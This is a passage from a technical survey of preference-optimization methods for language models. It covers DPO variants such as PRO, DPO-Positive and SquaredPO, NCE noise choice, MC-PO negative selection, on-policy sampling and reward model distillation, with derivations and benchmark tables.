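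The two added terms are smallest when each implicit reward is zero, its value at the start of training. So PRO in effect compares each labeled response with its own reference probability, and the probability of unseen text no longer appears in the calculation. The added terms grow like $\hat r^2/8$ when the implicit reward is near zero and like $|\hat r|/2$ when it is far from zero.

With a single label, the PRO loss is lowest when the implicit reward is 0.76 for the preferred response and −0.76 for the other. At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response would have to become about 1,900 times more likely. Most samples from the reference model cannot reach this target, and the same is true of NCA's target of $\ln 2$. The ties also shrink the reward differences. If people prefer one response 80 percent of the time, the correct difference is 1.39, but the minimum of the PRO loss gives 0.83, which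 corresponds to a preference of 70 percent.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with five values of $\beta$ and reported each method's best result on each test. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. PRO-B is a version for individually labeled responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
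| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO-B | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

The implicit reward of preferred responses stayed positive under PRO, while under DPO it rose at first and then declined. On another dataset, Anthropic-HH, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and their quality fell, while the length and quality of PRO's answers changed little.

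PRO-B also has a weight $\alpha$ on the regularizer, which mattered when labels were unbalanced. Guo and colleagues discarded 99 percent of the approved responses in Anthropic-HH and trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest. At the default $\alpha=2.5$, the model won only 5.6 percent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, while KTO won 22.6 percent. Raising $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold did not fix this, but raising $\alpha$ to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2 percent, above the 53.4 percent reached with the full dataset. They attribute this to $\alpha$ setting the maximum strength of the pull toward the reference model, while $\beta$ sets only how quickly the pull reaches that maximum.

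### Pushing the preferred response up directly

The simplest remedy is to add ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad\gamma>0.$$

The DPO gradient fades as the margin grows, but the push from the likelihood term does not. The likelihood term also removes the free shift. Multiplying the probabilities of all labeled responses by the same factor greater than one leaves the DPO loss unchanged but improves the likelihood term. For a flexible policy, the minimum therefore gives every unseen response a probability of zero, however small $\gamma$ is. Only limits on the model and on the length of training prevent this.

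Pang and colleagues found that DPO works badly on pairs with similar ratings, so they apply the likelihood loss only to those pairs. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the other pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It then fine-tunes on the preferred responses from pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, which make up 7,387 of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. They report better results than DPO on three chat benchmarks, and better results than discarding the pairs with similar ratings. Dividing the data this way keeps the two losses from conflicting on the same pair.

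DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. It puts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big).$$

When $\hat r_w$ is negative, the loss pushes the preferred response up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the dispreferred one down. In the earlier example with overlapping gradients, the upward push had to be 1.2 times the downward one to stop the fall, so any $\lambda$ above 0.2 would be enough. Once $\hat r_w$ is positive, the loss is ordinary DPO, and shifting both implicit rewards by the same amount again leaves it unchanged. The penalty doesn't rule out a fall in the preferred response's probability. With $\lambda=1$, implicit rewards of −1.0 for the preferred response and −4.8 for the dispreferred one give the same loss as 1.0 and −1.8,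 so a further drop in the dispreferred response can offset a drop in the preferred one.

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates a similar imbalance by weakening the training pressure that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses. It multiplies $\hat r_l$ by a factor between zero and one. The factor stays at one until the margin reaches a target proportional to the combined length of the responses, and then it shrinks. In the paper's experiments on InternVL3, a model that processes images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses stopped declining.

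Im and colleagues compared the likelihood term and DPO-Positive with DPO in the same setting as N-DPO. The last column gives the accuracy of Llama's length-averaged implicit reward on UltraFeedback pairs.

| Method | Mistral chat | Llama chat | OLMo chat | Mistral tests | Llama tests | OLMo tests | Llama reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 | 74.7 |
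| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 | 37.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | 61.9 |

DPO-Positive preserved general abilities on all three models but did not make any of them better at chat. Adding the likelihood term made Llama much worse at chat and left its implicit reward less accurate than chance. The Llama result calls for caution because the paper gives two different scores for Llama with the likelihood term on the older AlpacaEval test, 76.4 and 93.5 percent. Still, both methods had lower chat scores than DPO on every model, which suggests that keeping the preferred response probable can make a model learn less from the preference data.

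### A different divergence

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) keep a single pairwise term but derive it from an f-divergence penalty instead of the KL penalty used in DPO. An f-divergence is the average of $f(\rho(y))$ under the reference model, where $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and $f$ is a function with $f(1)=0$. The KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$.

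At the optimum, $r(x,y)-\beta f'(\rho(y))$ must be equal for all responses, since otherwise moving a little probability from one to another would improve the objective. Subtracting this equation for two responses gives

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta f'(\rho(y_w))-\beta f'(\rho(y_l)),$$

and the right-hand side takes the place of the usual difference in the DPO loss. The step requires every response to have a positive probability at the optimum. Pipano and colleagues prove that this holds, provided $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, exactly when that limit is minus infinity. Earlier work had also required $f$ to be convex, which turns out to be unnecessary.

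Their second condition concerns displacement. They show that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes only for responses in the dataset. Under that objective, moving probability to an unseen response with an equal or higher reward incurs no penalty. If $f$ is lowest at a point $c$ that is at most one, a response in the dataset therefore ends with at most $c$ times its reference probability. For $t\log t$, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum occurs at one or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to avoid a forced drop in probability, but not that it is sufficient.

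However, the condition depends on how one writes $f$. The function $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives exactly the KL divergence, because $\rho$ averages one under the reference model. Its derivative is $\log t$, so it also gives exactly the DPO loss, but its minimum is at $t=1$. DPO would therefore count as displacement-resistant too, so the condition cannot explain why one loss causes less displacement than another.

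SquaredPO uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which replaces DPO's $\beta\log\rho$ with $\beta(\log\rho)/\rho$. The paper that proposes this loss describes it as DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as a response becomes less likely. A calculation at $\beta=0.01$, the value in the paper's experiments, suggests why it moves the policy less. If the preferred response's log-density stays fixed, DPO has to lower the dispreferred response's log-density by 280 to reach a margin of 2.8, while SquaredPO has to lower it by only 4.2. The margin still doesn't determine both log-densities, since SquaredPO also gives a margin of about 2.8 when the preferred log-density falls by 2 and the dispreferred one by 4.24.

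Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarize Reddit posts and evaluated by how often its summaries beat those of the starting model. χPO is an earlier loss based on a convex $f$.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

The preferred summaries also lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6 percent kept falling in every later epoch under DPO and 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented DPO's decline in quality, but its summaries were never more than slightly better than the starting model's. On general chat benchmarks after one epoch, the two methods were almost equal (29.2 and 29.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2). Pipano and colleagues did not tune $\beta$ for SquaredPO, so it might do better with a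 setting that allows more change.

### When a preferred response should lose probability

Most of these methods treat a fall in preferred likelihood as an error, but whether it is an error depends on the other possible responses. In the earlier three-response example, B is the best response, A is the worst, and the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When annotators compare only A and B, minimizing the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ makes B three times as likely as A but does not determine C's probability. The table gives the exact minimum with each added term and the value of the KL-penalized objective $J$, which is 0.624 for the reference model.

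| Added term | A | B | C | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair's total fixed | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.787 |
| Pair's product fixed | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.774 |
| PRO's ties with the unseen response | 0.259 | 0.447 | 0.295 | 0.764 |
| Very small likelihood term | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.470 |
| Optimal policy | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.788 |

The first three terms come close to the optimal policy. The likelihood term ends below the reference model because it removes C altogether.

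Suppose annotators compare only A and C, the two weaker responses, and prefer C 67 percent of the time. Holding the combined probability of A and C constant raises C's probability from 0.30 to 0.42, and the other three terms also raise it. The optimal policy lowers it to 0.273 because it shifts probability to B, the stronger response. No method could learn this from comparisons of A and C alone, since they contain no information about B. But these terms raise C's probability when it should fall, whereas DPO alone leaves it undetermined.

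These terms in effect assume that a preferred response is better than what the reference model usually writes. This is reasonable if the preferred responses are correct solutions or come from a stronger model, but much less safe if each one is only the better of two weak samples from the reference model.

Asadi and colleagues report that, with their own method, raising the preferred response's probability does not always produce the best model. They usually got the best performance when some responses outside the dataset became more likely.

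## Choosing the responses to compare

When annotators compare only A and C, no extra term in the loss can show that B is the best response, but a comparison that includes B can. Coverage therefore depends on which responses are compared as well as on the loss. Researchers have studied a similar choice in NCE for longer, because NCE users must pick the noise distribution.

### Choosing the noise in NCE

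NCE requires noise that covers the data. It then recovers the correct likelihoods given unlimited samples and perfect optimization, but both conditions are hard to approximate when the noise is far from the data.

*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a simple task, locating the mean of a normal distribution. The data and the noise both have variance 1, and their means are $R$ apart. When $R$ is large, the classifier can separate nearly all the samples even with a poor estimate of the data's mean, so improving the estimate hardly lowers the loss. The loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the model equals the noise. Its lowest possible value shrinks roughly as $\exp(-R^2/8)$, which is about four millionths at $R=10$. Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes then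 needs exponentially many steps to get near the true mean. Giving every step the same length, however small the gradient, solves the problem in this example.

A better optimizer cannot help if the samples contain too little information. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, study a common choice, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data. Their data have $d$ independent coordinates, each with a density proportional to $\exp(-x^4/\sigma^4)$ and scaled to a variance of 1. They prove that, as the number of samples $n$ grows, the mean squared error of the NCE estimate is $\exp(\Omega(d))/n$. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. In one coordinate, the data and noise have an overlap of 0.99, where 1 means identical. The overlaps multiply across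 coordinates, so the total overlap is about 0.38 for 100 coordinates and 0.00007 for 1,000.

It would be natural to conclude that the noise should equal the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, show that other noise can do better. They fix the total number of real and noise samples and minimize the mean squared error for large samples. If nearly all the samples are noise, or if the noise is already very close to the data, the best noise distribution is

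$$p_n(y)\propto p_d(y)\,\big\|I^{-1}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big\|,$$

with the gradient taken at the true parameters. The matrix $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much a sample reveals about each parameter. The formula favors outcomes that are common in the data and whose log-density is sensitive to the parameters. For example, when estimating the variance of a normal distribution, the best noise avoids values exactly one standard deviation from the mean, because a small change in the variance leaves the density there unchanged. If the noise also has to be normal, with as many noise samples as real ones, its best variance is 3.84 times that of the data.

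This formula is hard to use directly because it requires the density we are trying to learn. Chehab and colleagues derived it for models that are already normalized, as language models are.

### Which comparisons are informative

In DPO, the dispreferred response takes the place of the noise sample in NCE. NCE requires the noise probabilities, but DPO only predicts which response in a given pair is preferred, so the pairs can come from any source. The source does affect how much the model learns from each label.

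Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,y)$, and let $d$ be the difference in reward between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that one label provides about the weights is

$$\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\,\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top}.$$

The product $\sigma(d)\sigma(-d)$ is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, 0.16 when one wins 80 percent of the time, and 0.01 when one wins 99 percent of the time. Easy comparisons are therefore uninformative, much like comparisons with noise samples far from the data. But the information also depends on the difference in features, so comparing nearly identical responses provides little information even if annotators are evenly divided.

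"Hard" comparisons can thus be either the most or the least useful, depending on what makes them hard. Comparing two answers of similar quality but different content is more informative than comparing two answers that the network represents similarly. Training on the latter also tends to lower the likelihood of the preferred response.

Fisch and colleagues analyze an extreme case, a model that draws each word independently of the others. Suppose it is trained to prefer "the film was good" to "the film was bad". The shared words cancel, so training only makes "good" more likely and "bad" less likely. The preferred sentence gains probability at first, but starts to lose it once "good" makes up about a quarter of the words the model produces. Eventually, nearly all the probability goes to "good good good good". Real language models take context into account, so this example shows only how training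 on a pair with few differences can make the preferred response less likely.

Close comparisons also need more labels. If annotators prefer one response 52 percent of the time, a single label still records a clear winner, and DPO can keep widening the margin as if everyone agreed.

### Linking the responses to a prompt

More responses per prompt improve coverage only if the comparisons connect them. Suppose annotators compare response A with B and response C with D. With enough labels, this determines the ratio of probabilities within each pair, but the policy can still divide probability between the two pairs in any way. Comparing B with C would determine that division, whereas adding a separate comparison of E with F would introduce another undetermined ratio.

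When the number of labels is limited, it also matters which responses win. Many datasets pair the top-ranked response with one or more of the others. If A wins all its comparisons with B, C and D, the loss keeps falling as A's margin over each of them grows, so there is no finite solution, and the relative probabilities of B, C and D remain undetermined. In general, the comparisons have a finite solution only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

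Repeated labels make such upsets more likely. A single consistent ranking of all four responses compares every pair but contains no upsets, so training on it still rewards ever larger margins.

### Choosing dispreferred responses with the current model

Chen and colleagues, who derived DPO as a way to estimate a normalizing constant in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, use this interpretation to choose the dispreferred responses. In their model, the gradient of the log normalizing constant is the average gradient of the implicit reward over samples from the model itself. Responses with high implicit rewards contribute most to this average, so the method, MC-PO, selects them more often:

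1. Take a prompt, its preferred response and several lower-ranked candidates.
2. Compute each response's implicit reward $\hat r$ under the current model.
3. Apply a softmax to these rewards to get selection probabilities.
4. Draw one response and use it as the dispreferred response in the DPO loss.
5. Update the model, then recompute the probabilities for later examples.

At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the choice is random. If four candidates later have implicit rewards of 0.5, 0, −1 and −2, their relative chances of selection are 52, 32, 12 and 4 percent. The method thus concentrates on responses that the model has wrongly made more likely or has not yet made much less likely. (As written, the algorithm can also draw the preferred response itself, which gives a pair with no gradient.)

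Chen and colleagues trained two models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. They used the top response as the preferred one and dropped the runner-up to reduce label noise. This also removed the preferred response's closest competitor. MC-PO selected the response to compare with the preferred one from the remaining five, while DPO used one of the five at random. They trained a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its own responses. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another chat test. CPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

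| Method | Mistral-7B, Alpaca | Mistral-7B, Arena | Llama-8B, Alpaca | Llama-8B, Arena | Llama-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | Llama-8B-Instruct, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| CPO | 24.3 | 49.7 | 29.1 | 55.3 | 65.3 | 77.9 |
| KTO | 23.0 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 53.4 | 60.4 | 71.2 |
| NCA | 17.3 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 53.4 | 58.0 | 72.4 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 76.7 |

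MC-PO beat all ten existing methods in five of the six comparisons, but took about 30 percent more training time. The large gains over DPO on Mistral are uncertain, because DPO's results there had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points across three random seeds. The gain was small when all the candidates came from the same model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity.

Adding more dispreferred responses helped more when MC-PO selected them than when they were chosen at random. On Llama-8B, going from one to three random responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.7 to 34.4. With MC-PO's selection, the same change raised it from 35.8 to 37.4. Pairing the preferred response with every candidate in ordinary DPO took four times as long to train and scored 34.2. The preferred response wins every one of these pairs, so they add little information about how the other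 responses compare with one another.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped two tokens in each preferred response and added this near-copy to the candidates. Always using the near-copy as the dispreferred response produced a model that won only 1.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Choosing randomly among all the candidates gave 23.6 percent, and MC-PO gave 29.0 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that MC-PO finds responses that are close in meaning rather than wording. But its score was still 6.8 points lower than without the near-copies, so its selection rule did not completely prevent the harm they caused.

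### Sampling new responses during training

MC-PO chooses from a fixed set of candidates, so it cannot detect probability that has moved to text outside that set, but sampling from the current model can. In the earlier example, where the data compared only A and B, one policy fit the data perfectly while giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Its implicit rewards predict that C would beat B 84 percent of the time, but annotators would choose C 33 percent of the time. The existing comparisons cannot expose this error because none of them include C, whereas 32 percent of new pairs sampled from the policy would compare C with A or B.

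Another 64 percent of the new pairs would contain C twice and provide no training signal. Sampling from the current model produces the responses it now favors, but these become more alike as the model's distribution becomes more concentrated. Mixing in responses from the reference model or from other models would keep some variety.

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh samples help. They trained a reward model on fixed preference data and used it to score new responses, so the human labels stayed the same throughout. In one artificial task, the best responses were very short and the reference model rarely wrote them. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster on this task when it sampled new responses more often. In another task, the best responses were close to the average length in the data, and how often it sampled hardly mattered.

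Frequent sampling helped most when Tajwar and colleagues also skewed the preference data toward short responses, away from what the reference model usually wrote. Fresh samples also worked better in experiments with two other algorithms on AlpacaFarm. They also found that methods that push down some responses, as DPO does, generally outperformed methods that only raise the likelihood of good ones. The benefits of fresh sampling and of pushing down responses were complementary. Some reuse of samples was harmless or even helpful, and PPO tolerated eight updates on the same samples because it limits the influence of outdated ones.

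Chen and colleagues' online version, OnMC-PO, generates new responses from the current model at three points in training and has a larger model pick the best. On Llama-8B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 66.9 to 72.6. Online DPO with random dispreferred responses also scored 72.6, so the gain on this test seems to come from the new responses rather than from MC-PO's selection rule. The rule did make a difference on Arena-Hard, where OnMC-PO scored 77.7 percent and online DPO scored 73.3.

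They explain the benefit of online training by proving that the estimated gradient of the log normalizing constant is unbiased if the preferred response is a sample from the model. This explanation is incomplete because the learning signal comes from the judge, who picks the best of several samples. If the preferred response were a random sample, the average gradient of the full loss would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

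Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on coverage in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. A policy covers the target well if the features of its responses vary at least as much in every direction as those of the target's responses.

Suppose there are only two possible responses and the optimal policy gives each a probability of 0.5, so half of all sampled pairs contain both. If the initial model gives one of them a probability of 0.01, only 2 percent of its pairs contain both, and learning takes about 25 times as many pairs. Once training has raised that probability to 0.2, 32 percent of pairs contain both, so each round of training makes the next round's data more informative.

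Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO, which collects each batch of pairs from the current model, needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. $C$ is the worst coverage ratio among policies as far from the target as the initial model may be. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the initial model needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the two totals are $4.6\,C$ and $10{,}000\,C$.

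The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the policy is a softmax of known features and can represent the optimum. It also requires each batch to be larger than about $C$, which can grow exponentially with the distance to the target. If a model almost never writes a good response, the first batch would have to be enormous, so on-policy sampling cannot fix the model. Kim and colleagues propose choosing part of the data in advance to cover all feature directions, and prove that two rounds are then enough.

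### Labeling more pairs with a reward model

New responses need new labels, and an explicit reward model can supply them without more human work. Fisch and colleagues call their version reward model distillation. They first train a reward model on the human preferences, then score pairs of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and train the policy to match the difference in reward $r$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r(x,y_1)+\hat r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

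The pairs need no human labels, so only compute limits their number. Scoring a response is much faster than generating one. Because the reward differences are finite, the loss does not push margins to infinity as DPO does with single labels.

Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the optimal policy for the reward $r$ if the policy can represent any distribution, the reference model gives every response some probability, and the data include every possible pair of responses to each prompt. The reward need not come from a Bradley-Terry model. No real dataset contains every pair, and without enough linked pairs the loss leaves the policy as underdetermined as DPO does. Distilling on more pairs can reduce this problem, but the policy will then also learn the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text.

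To guard against such errors, they also train against several reward models and add a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The penalty directly limits how far the average log-density of the reference model's samples can fall.

They tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and scored the results with a separate reward model, which tended to give longer summaries higher scores. They also varied how often the longer summary won in the training data, from 20 to 80 percent of the time. When it won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO, and the version with several reward models generally did best. When it won more than 60 percent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

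On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which the researchers had not skewed, the gains were small. The version with several reward models won 49.7 percent of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 percent. The version with a single reward model won 48.2 percent and lost the same share. These experiments reused the pairs from the preference data, so they test resistance to biased labels, not the benefit of wider coverage.

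Kim and colleagues combine distillation with new samples from the current model. They prove that this combination can learn faster than DPO because a reward model gives the size of each difference, while a preference label is one random outcome. For example, estimating an 80 percent preference to within about 2 percentage points takes about 400 labels. In their experiments, both DPO and distillation worked better with new samples than with fixed data and kept improving from round to round, whereas some existing methods got worse with more rounds.
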